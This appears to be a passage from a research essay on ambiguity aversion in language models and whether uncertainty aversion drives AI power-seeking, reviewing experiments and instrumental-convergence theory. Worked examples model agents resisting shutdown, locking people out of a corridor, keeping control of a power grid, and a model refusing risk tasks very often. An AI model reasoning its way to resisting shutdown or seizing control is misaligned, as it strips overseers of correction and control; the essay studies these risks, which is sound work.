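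Qwen3-4B, the model studied most closely, followed expected value almost exactly when the odds were given. If it treated the unknown urn as an even split, both urns had the same expected value, and breaking ties in favor of the known urn would be enough to produce the result. Since only red paid, a model that assigned a low probability to drawing red from the unknown urn would also avoid it, even without any aversion to ambiguity.

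### Remembering the puzzle

Textbooks and papers have discussed Ellsberg's urns for decades, so the models' training data probably includes both the question and the usual answer. A model might reproduce that answer without avoiding unknown odds in other situations.

Another result from Bini and colleagues makes this more plausible. Telling twelve models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to questions about preferences by about 4 percentage points. When the researchers added a summary of well-known findings on human biases, the share of rational answers to a set of questions about risk fell by 29 points. The models may have treated the summary as a guide to how they should answer. What models learned about Ellsberg's puzzle in training could have a similar effect, even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

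One way to test for recall is to disguise the puzzle. Suppose one box holds equal numbers of left and right gloves, and another holds an unknown mix. An agent must choose a box and draw one glove from it for a customer who needs a left one. In a second version, the customer needs a right one. The problem has the same structure as Ellsberg's, but a model is less likely to recognize it. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a related technique to study the origins of decision biases, with safe options and lotteries that pay in invented currencies called Tanas and Tenits.

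Researchers could also change the puzzle so that the famous answer is wrong. If the agent knows that at least 60 percent of the gloves in the mixed box are left-handed, that box is better for a customer who needs a left glove, even in the worst case. A maxmin agent would choose it, but a model that has only learned to avoid unknown mixtures might not.

Experiments on ambiguity attitudes should also vary the scenario. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares models' decisions in navigation, emergency medicine and investment. In each task, the model first reports how dangerous the situation seems and then decides what to do. A similar design for ambiguity would help distinguish a pessimistic belief from a dislike of not knowing the odds.

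Models do not always act on the beliefs they state, so asking for those beliefs is not enough. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports that irrelevant cues changed the investment recommendations of GPT models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, although the models' probability estimates stayed close to correct.

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) used Ellsberg-style urns to measure how closely the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility. As Helzner acknowledges, the method cannot detect ambiguity aversion, because it assumes that the model holds a single probability for each event.

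### What newer models do when they know the odds

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on risk. They offered each model a choice between a gamble, with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15 tokens. The sure amount at which a model stops choosing the gamble shows how much it values the gamble. This value rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as perfectly risk-neutral. They suggest that newer models more often calculate the gamble's expected value and choose whichever option is worth more.

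That calculation does not resolve Ellsberg's problem, because the model must choose its own probability for the unknown urn. If it assumes an even split, the two urns come out equal. Results for GPT-4 are therefore weak evidence of what current models would do, and a method like Mikaelson and colleagues' would be more informative than another choice between two equal prizes. Researchers could lower the prize for the known urn until the model switched to the unknown one, as Kelsey and le Roux did with people.

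The stakes would also have to vary. GPT-5.6 valued a gamble at its average payoff when that payoff was $10, but at about 8 percent less when it was $10 million. For Claude Opus 5, the discount grew from about 5 to 15 percent. Opus 5 was also more cautious with tokens meant for a person than with its own, valuing the same gamble at 7.98 tokens for the person and 9.10 for itself.

Mikaelson and colleagues then told the models that the tokens would determine something of value, such as extra computing power for an AI or money for a person. Of the 20 statistically reliable changes in behavior, 18 were toward more caution. GPT-5.6's behavior did not change at all. These consequences existed only in the prompt, and the researchers take no position on whether the models treated them as real. They also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent.

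### Information without a price

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, let models read about two options before choosing. Seven cards covered topics such as cost, timing and reliability, and a model could open up to two, three or four of them. The six models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, opened nearly as many cards as they were allowed. When the limit was four, each model averaged at least 3.98.

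This may not show a strong desire for information, because the cards were free and a model that named none was asked again to name some. The models also had to name all their cards before reading any, so they could not use one card to decide whether they needed another.

Charging for information would make a model's choice more revealing. In one scenario, a safe option preserves $200,000 of a $600,000 fund, and a gamble has a 10 to 50 percent chance of preserving all of it. An ambiguity-neutral agent that considers every chance in that range equally likely values the gamble at $180,000, so it chooses the safe option. If a card revealed the exact chance, the agent could gamble only when the chance was above one third, which would make the card worth about $20,800. The card is worth nothing to a maxmin agent, because in the worst case the agent would choose the safe option anyway. A model that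 bought the card for $10,000 would be acting like the neutral agent.

Reading cards made GPT-4.1's choices more consistent across gain and loss wordings, but not GPT-4o-mini's. With no cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 62 percentage points less often when the prompt described outcomes as losses instead of gains. With four cards, the gap fell to 4 points. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 60 points without cards and 66 with four. GPT-4.1's improvement is hard to interpret because most of the cards argued against the gamble, which could have pushed the model toward the safe option under either wording.

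### Varied output and investigation

Language models can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how random their word choice is, and developers often generate many answers and keep the best. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that producing varied answers is not the same as investigating. An investigator has competing hypotheses, predicts what each possible experiment would show if each hypothesis were true, and runs the most informative experiment.

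Suppose one of eight additives makes a material brittle. An agent that tests them one at a time in random order needs an average of 4.4 tests to identify it, while an agent that tests a mixture of half the remaining suspects each time needs three. The first mixture test provides one bit of information, compared with 0.54 bits for the first single-additive test. Raising the sampling temperature might make the first agent's order more random, but it would not reduce the average number of tests.

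Amayuelas and colleagues reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that choose actions to improve their predictions, update those predictions from the results, and keep what they learned after the conversation ends. They argue that current agents do not qualify because a language model's weights normally stay fixed during use. They leave open whether a model could do some of this within a conversation, using only the text in its context.

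Their definition of curiosity is stricter than a test of information seeking needs to be. A model that bought a useful report and forgot it the next day would not count as curious, even though it had sought information. The argument also rests on how the systems are built, not on measurements of how often models choose informative actions.

### Exploring, asking and checking

Bandit problems provide such a measure, since an agent has to decide when an uncertain option is worth trying. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3 earned good rewards in a bandit task but showed no sign of choosing options because they were uncertain, which is called directed exploration. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest.

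*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested 20 newer models on choices between options described either by their odds or by a history of past outcomes. Models trained to reason step by step behaved similarly in both cases and came close to maximizing their expected payoff, while conversational models often chose differently when they saw a history. Reasoning models can therefore make good use of evidence that someone else has collected. In a bandit problem, they would also have to give up some reward to collect the evidence themselves.

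An assistant faces the same trade-off when it can ask the user a question or check a file before acting. Suppose a user tells it to delete "the old reports". Deleting the wrong ones would waste 60 minutes of the user's time, answering a question would take 5, and doing the job without the assistant would take 8. An ambiguity-neutral assistant that sees a 5 percent chance of a misunderstanding expects to waste 3 minutes of the user's time by going ahead. That is less than the 5 minutes a question would take, so it does not ask. A maxmin assistant that cannot rule out a 15 percent chance expects to waste 9 minutes in the worst case, so it asks.

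If the user is busy and a question would take 10 minutes, the maxmin assistant declines the job instead. Ambiguity aversion can therefore lead to either questions or refusals, depending on how long a question takes. A neutral assistant would also ask if it put the chance of a misunderstanding at 10 percent and the question took 5 minutes, so asking alone does not show ambiguity aversion.

Refusal is a realistic outcome, since Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused very often in their tests of risk. But models could not pay to find out more in these tests, so the results cannot show whether Claude would have asked or checked if it could.

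### Testing the link

Neither Bini and colleagues nor Tak and colleagues measured how much information their models would buy, and Chandramouli and Gernand did not measure ambiguity aversion. Their results therefore cannot show whether a model that prefers known odds also seeks more information. An experiment could test this by measuring both in the same model.

The gloves would work for the first part. The researchers could measure ambiguity aversion as Li, Turmunkh and Wakker did with people, by finding the share of left gloves at which the model is indifferent between a box with known contents and the mixed box, then repeating this for right gloves. If both answers were 45 percent, they would add up to 90, 10 points short of the 100 that indicates neutrality. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) records how much people staked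 on similar bets and could provide a human comparison.

In the second part, the model could get a report on the mix in exchange for something else. It should have to give up something it needs, such as some of a limited number of searches for a later task, so that giving up too much would hurt its performance. The researchers would also have to vary its other options, because ambiguity aversion can reduce how much it will give up for the report when a safe option is available. A third part would let the model learn only by drawing gloves for real customers. If models resemble the people in Anderson's experiment, they will give up too much for reports and try the unfamiliar box too rarely.

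Comparing models with one another would provide only weak evidence. With twelve models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and models from the same company are not independent. Changing a single model's attitude to ambiguity would be a better test. Tak and colleagues did this by adding a pattern associated with sadness to the models' internal activity, which made Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 choose the known urn less often. If the same change also lowered what a model would pay for the report when no safe option was available, that would suggest that its ambiguity aversion had been driving its demand for information. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers would have to check that the change had not simply made the model worse at arithmetic.

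## Whether aversion to uncertainty leads to seeking power

Buying a report and asking a question are mild ways to reduce uncertainty. An agent could also take control of whatever it does not understand. The worry is that a dislike of uncertainty would drive artificial agents toward power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, options or influence that would serve many different goals. The argument needs five premises:

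1. The agent dislikes not knowing which model of the world is right.
2. It reduces this uncertainty instead of avoiding it or hedging against it.
3. Control reduces the uncertainty more cheaply than observation does.
4. Seeking control removes more ambiguity than it creates.
5. No safer option, such as asking people, works as well.

Designers can make the first premise true, since pessimistic learning algorithms already penalize actions whose results the agent can't estimate well. Whether the other four premises hold depends on the situation. An agent with a familiar option may keep choosing it, as agents in certainty traps do, without trying to reduce its uncertainty.

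### A mirrored example

Suppose an agent can leave a situation alone or take control of it. Leaving it alone has a known 0.5 chance of success, while taking control has a chance that could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. A Bayesian agent that estimates this chance at 0.6 takes control. A maxmin agent judges each option by its lowest possible chance of success, so it compares 0.3 with 0.5 and leaves the situation alone. If the chances are swapped, so that taking control has the known chance, the Bayesian agent leaves the situation alone and the maxmin agent takes control.

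| Chance of success if left alone | Chance of success under control | Bayesian agent | Maxmin agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Takes control | Leaves it alone |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.5 | Leaves it alone | Takes control |

Ambiguity aversion favors whichever option the agent understands better. An agent that has never run a power grid may have records of how the grid performs under human operators but not under the agent's control. Ambiguity aversion then gives it a reason to leave the operators in charge. If the agent has run the grid for ten years, ambiguity aversion could instead make it reluctant to hand control back.

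The maxmin rule is also extreme. A milder agent might give weight α to the lowest chance and 1 − α to the highest. It would value the ambiguous option at 0.9 − 0.6α, which is below 0.5 only if α is above two thirds. In Dembo and colleagues' portfolio experiment, nearly everyone's weight on the worse case was below 0.65. An agent with a typical human attitude would therefore make the same choices as the Bayesian in both rows.

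### Watching, avoiding and controlling

A hospital robot carries samples along a corridor that people sometimes block. A trip is worth 10 if the corridor is clear and nothing if it is blocked, and the chance of a blockage could be anything from 10 to 50 percent. An ambiguity-neutral agent that considers every chance in this range equally likely values a trip at 7, while a maxmin agent values it at 5.

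The robot could learn the exact chance of a blockage, use a camera before each trip to see whether the corridor is clear, or lock everyone else out. It may also be able to take an elevator, a slower route that is always worth 7. The table shows the most value each agent would give up per trip for each measure.

| Measure | Neutral, no elevator | Maxmin, no elevator | Neutral, elevator | Maxmin, elevator |
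| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn the exact chance | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Camera | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Lock | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The lock is worth the most in every column, including the neutral agent's, because it guarantees a clear corridor, whereas information only helps the robot choose a route. Ambiguity aversion raises the lock's value from 3 to 5 when the robot has no other route, but not when it can take the elevator.

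Even with an elevator, ambiguity aversion can lead an agent to choose control. Suppose the camera costs 0.2 per trip and the lock costs 1.5. After costs, either agent gains 1.5 from the lock, while the camera gives the neutral agent 1.9 and the maxmin agent 1.3. The neutral agent therefore prefers the camera and the maxmin agent prefers the lock. The camera's benefit depends on how often people block the corridor, which the agent does not know, while the lock works equally well however often they would have blocked it.

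The choice between control and observation therefore depends on the price of each. In *Information is Power*, the agents could freeze a moving particle with a single built-in action, which made control unusually easy. Both hospital robots would choose the camera if the lock's price were 2 per trip.

### When control creates ambiguity

The figures for the lock are based on it being certain to work, but people may not tolerate it. Suppose the chance that they tolerate it is between 60 and 100 percent, and that otherwise they switch the robot off, which makes the trip worthless. The neutral agent now values a trip with the lock at 8, and the maxmin agent values it at 6. If the lock is free and the elevator is the only alternative, the neutral agent locks the corridor and the maxmin agent takes the elevator.

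States that arm themselves because they doubt their rivals' intentions face a similar problem, since arming can make those rivals harder to predict. An agent that gains power by building more capable systems might not be able to predict those systems either. Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* models an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Under certain designs for self-improvement, the AI may not develop more power because it would then face the same control problem that people have with AI, and the new capability could deprive it of the resources it needs for paperclips.

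Gans's argument does not require ambiguity aversion, but ambiguity aversion would strengthen it, because an agent has little evidence about the effects of a form of control that nobody has used before. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent tends to avoid causing unprecedented events partly for this reason.

### Do universal agents seek control to reduce uncertainty?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can come directly from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open, even when power doesn't immediately increase reward. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could do these calculations. A variant called Self-AIXI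 learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan.

Hayashi and Takahashi relate Self-AIXI's learning to empowerment, an agent's influence over its later observations. Exact empowerment is hard to calculate, so researchers often use an approximation called variational empowerment, which is never higher than the true value. In their derivation, the two are related as follows:

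variational empowerment = empowerment − sum of D(π*‖ζ) over the coming steps

Here π* is the optimal policy and ζ is Self-AIXI's current prediction of its own actions. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence D shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that learning to act optimally also maximizes variational empowerment.

However, the derivation shows only that the approximation gets closer to the true value, not that the agent moves to a state where the true value is higher. For example, an agent in a room with four lamp buttons has two bits of empowerment. If the divergence starts at 0.5 bits, learning raises variational empowerment from 1.5 bits to 2. A room next door with eight buttons offers three bits, but the derivation doesn't imply that the agent will go there.

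The result would also hold if the agent moved to a room with less control. If the highest reward is in a room with only one button, an optimal agent goes to that room, where its empowerment is zero. The divergence still shrinks to zero as the agent learns, but variational empowerment falls from 1.5 bits to zero.

Another difficulty is that empowerment depends on the most informative way of choosing actions, whereas the derivation uses the actions of the optimal policy. If that policy always presses the best of the four buttons, the agent's choice conveys no information, so the quantity in the derivation is zero even though the agent's empowerment is two bits.

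Hayashi and Takahashi argue in prose that their agent will prefer states with more control. They imagine two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which offers more actions. An agent that seeks empowerment prefers that region, while one that maximizes only external reward might be indifferent. But a reward maximizer that plans ahead would also prefer the region with more actions if they might lead to higher reward later, which is the usual instrumental reason for seeking power. If the extra actions could never lead to more reward, AIXI would have no reason to prefer that region, and Hayashi and Takahashi accept that their agent eventually performs as well as AIXI.

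The link to uncertainty comes from free energy, which Hayashi and Takahashi write as roughly the agent's surprise minus its variational empowerment. An agent can lower its free energy by predicting better or by raising variational empowerment, but the two can conflict. In the alarm-machine example, empowerment favored playing with the display over the inspection that would have settled the question. The agent is also Bayesian, so it has no aversion to ambiguity. Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as primarily conceptual and report no experiments.

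### An agent that keeps checking

Other arguments for power-seeking don't need ambiguity aversion. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a modest goal could do this. Bostrom describes one that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to verify that it had made 32 and that they met the specifications, and then test them again and again. Each test is worth less than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do, it keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

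Suppose the agent starts with a 1 percent chance of having made a mistake, and each check finds and fixes 90 percent of the remaining mistakes. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The agent never stops if checking has no downside, but it stops after three checks if it treats each one as being as bad as losing 0.005 percentage points of success.

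Ambiguity aversion makes little difference to this result. A maxmin agent that cannot rule out a 10 percent chance of a mistake runs four checks instead of three. If it also cannot rule out that the checks are useless, it runs none, because in the worst case they use resources and achieve nothing. Endless checking comes from maximizing the chance of success when further checks use no resources.

To prevent this, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) proposes rounding the estimated chance of success or slightly penalizing extra actions and resources. If the agent rounds to three decimal places, it stops after two checks, because 0.9999 becomes 1. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to Bostrom's later book on the subject, notes that short time horizons, goals that need few resources and some risk-averse preferences also make large investments in infrastructure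 less attractive. These remedies are less useful for an agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because more resources would let it make more paperclips.

### Why many goals favor keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns the idea of instrumental convergence into a mathematical theory. It measures an agent's power in a given state by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the reward for each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent with only one possible outcome can expect a reward of 0.5, one that can choose between two outcomes can expect 0.67, and one that can choose among nine can expect 0.9.

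"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (Turner et al., 2021) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. These symmetries occur in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed. The agents in the theorem know how their environment works and are not averse to uncertainty. They keep their options open because more goals require them to be running than require them to be off.

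*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to agents that do not act optimally. It uses the video game Pac-Man as an example, where the player can die immediately or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of the six, so a utility maximizer survives in the other four. The paper's theorem applies to decision rules that are retargetable, meaning that changing their goals or other settings can redirect them from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one.

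The count can change if the agent is averse to ambiguity. In this example, an agent can accept shutdown or stay on and aim for one of two other outcomes, with the same six assignments of utility. In the table's second row, the agent does not know how well it can control what happens if it stays on. Its chance of getting the outcome it aims for is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and if it fails, it gets the other one. In the third row, it does not know what people will do after shutting it down. The chance that shutdown leads to the expected outcome is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and otherwise shutdown leads to something worth 0. The ambiguity-neutral agent puts both chances at 0.6.

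| What is ambiguous | Neutral agent stays on | Maxmin agent stays on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| The result of staying on | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| The result of shutdown | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Ambiguity aversion makes the agent accept shutdown for most goals it could have when staying on is the less familiar option, but resist shutdown for every goal when it distrusts what would follow.

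Ambiguity aversion can also affect which options an agent discovers. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward could lead it to seek the treasures in other rooms. They expect algorithms that explore better to be easier to retarget, and so more likely to seek power. By the same reasoning, a learner whose ambiguity aversion keeps it from exploring would be less likely to seek power, because it would not learn how to gain power.

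The theorems rely on counting possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove people will build agents that seek power over the world, and they call extending their theory to advanced trained systems speculation.

### When power-seeking can be predicted

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney asks how much we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its final goals. He assumes the agent maximizes expected utility, and he measures its power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can bring about.

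If one option offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option expands the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so these results often do not apply.

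Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can solve this problem. His proof compares two kinds of influence over four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each option for two agents.

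| Agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that finds every outcome but one acceptable wants protection from that outcome, while an agent that finds only one outcome acceptable wants a better chance of getting it. We can't say which kind of influence an agent would prefer without knowing something about its goals.

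It is easier to predict whether an agent will seek power when it has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every expected-utility maximizer would find that chance attractive, unless it already had very good prospects or stood to lose a great deal by trying. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be much less useful for predicting how agents behave in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals face rivals and must give up other things they want in order to gain power.

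In Tarsney's model, agents know the odds of every chance event, but an agent making an unprecedented attempt to gain such power probably wouldn't know its odds of success. Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0, and the agent's current prospects 0.5. If the chance of success could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, the choice is the same as in the first row of the mirrored example, so the Bayesian agent makes the attempt and the maxmin agent does not.

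Tarsney also counts gathering free information as gaining power, using an argument similar to Good's theorem. A maxmin agent that would give something up to avoid partial information, or to have fewer options, does not always want more power in this sense.

Some philosophers doubt that power is a convergent goal. Tarsney cites Gallow, who accepts that some goals are convergent but excludes power, and Thorstad, who argues that the formal results give little support to fears of catastrophe. Tarsney defends the basic claim but doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals or be hard to align with human values. He also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If everyone ordering a pizza will accept anyone's suggestion, each person has the power to choose the toppings. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer to each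 other.

### Uncertainty about goals

The opposing view is that uncertainty restrains agents. Eckersley argues that an agent that is unsure what is right is more likely to tolerate others' choices. He conjectures that powerful agents with mathematically certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

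Eckersley bases the case for uncertain objectives on impossibility theorems in ethics, which show that some sets of appealing principles contradict each other because they form a cycle, as when one principle ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, and a third ranks C above A. He proves that an agent that assigns probabilities to such rankings must give at least one of the n principles in a cycle a chance of 1/n or more of being violated. With three principles, this is at least 33 percent.

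The theorem supports uncertainty about goals, but Eckersley does not prove that such uncertainty prevents power-seeking. He supports that step partly by observing that totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty.

An agent can also be uncertain about its goals and still act as though it had a single fixed one. If it assigns a 60 percent probability to goal A and 40 percent to goal B, it can maximize the weighted average of the two, and it then has as much use for resources as any other maximizer. The exception in Eckersley's second conjecture could be very broad, because people who can switch an agent off threaten almost anything it might want to achieve.

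Whether an agent averse to uncertainty seeks power depends largely on what it does when it is unsure. One rule Eckersley suggests is to act only if the option most likely to be best leads the next by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, an agent that gives two options 55 and 45 percent chances of being best would ask, while at 75 and 25 percent it would act. Eckersley lists other responses, including doing nothing, choosing at random and, for very capable agents, conducting research to break the tie. An agent that chose research might want more resources to do it.

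*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) studies a related situation in which an AI does not know its objective until a person reveals it later. The AI maximizes its expected performance over the objectives it considers plausible, which gives it a reason to keep its options open. This can make the AI careful not to break things, but also reluctant to give up power it might need. Turner's proposed method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals, which discourages both damage and large gains in power.

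Uncertainty about goals is different from uncertainty about the world. An AI that manages a dam may not know whether the town would rather protect its farms or its old mill, and it may not know how much rain will fall. If it controlled more floodgates, it would depend less on the rain forecast, but it wouldn't learn what the town wants. The townspeople can tell it which they prefer, though they may know no more about the weather than it does. The AI could therefore defer to them about its goals and still want more control over the river.

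Suppose a plan to lower the reservoir is worth 10 if the town wants it and −10 if it doesn't, and the chance that the town wants it could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. The AI can carry out the plan, drop it for a value of 0, or ask the town and do what it says. A neutral AI that puts the chance at 0.6 values acting without asking at 2 and asking at 6. A maxmin AI values acting without asking at −4 and asking at 3. The neutral AI would give up as much as 4 in value to ask, and the maxmin AI as much as 3. So both have a reason to leave the townspeople able to refuse.

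That reason weakens as the AI grows more confident. A neutral AI that is 98 percent sure the town wants the plan would gain only 0.2 by asking, so if asking carries a penalty of 1, it goes ahead without asking. A maxmin AI that cannot rule out a chance as low as 80 percent that the town wants the plan would gain 2 by asking in the worst case, so it still asks.
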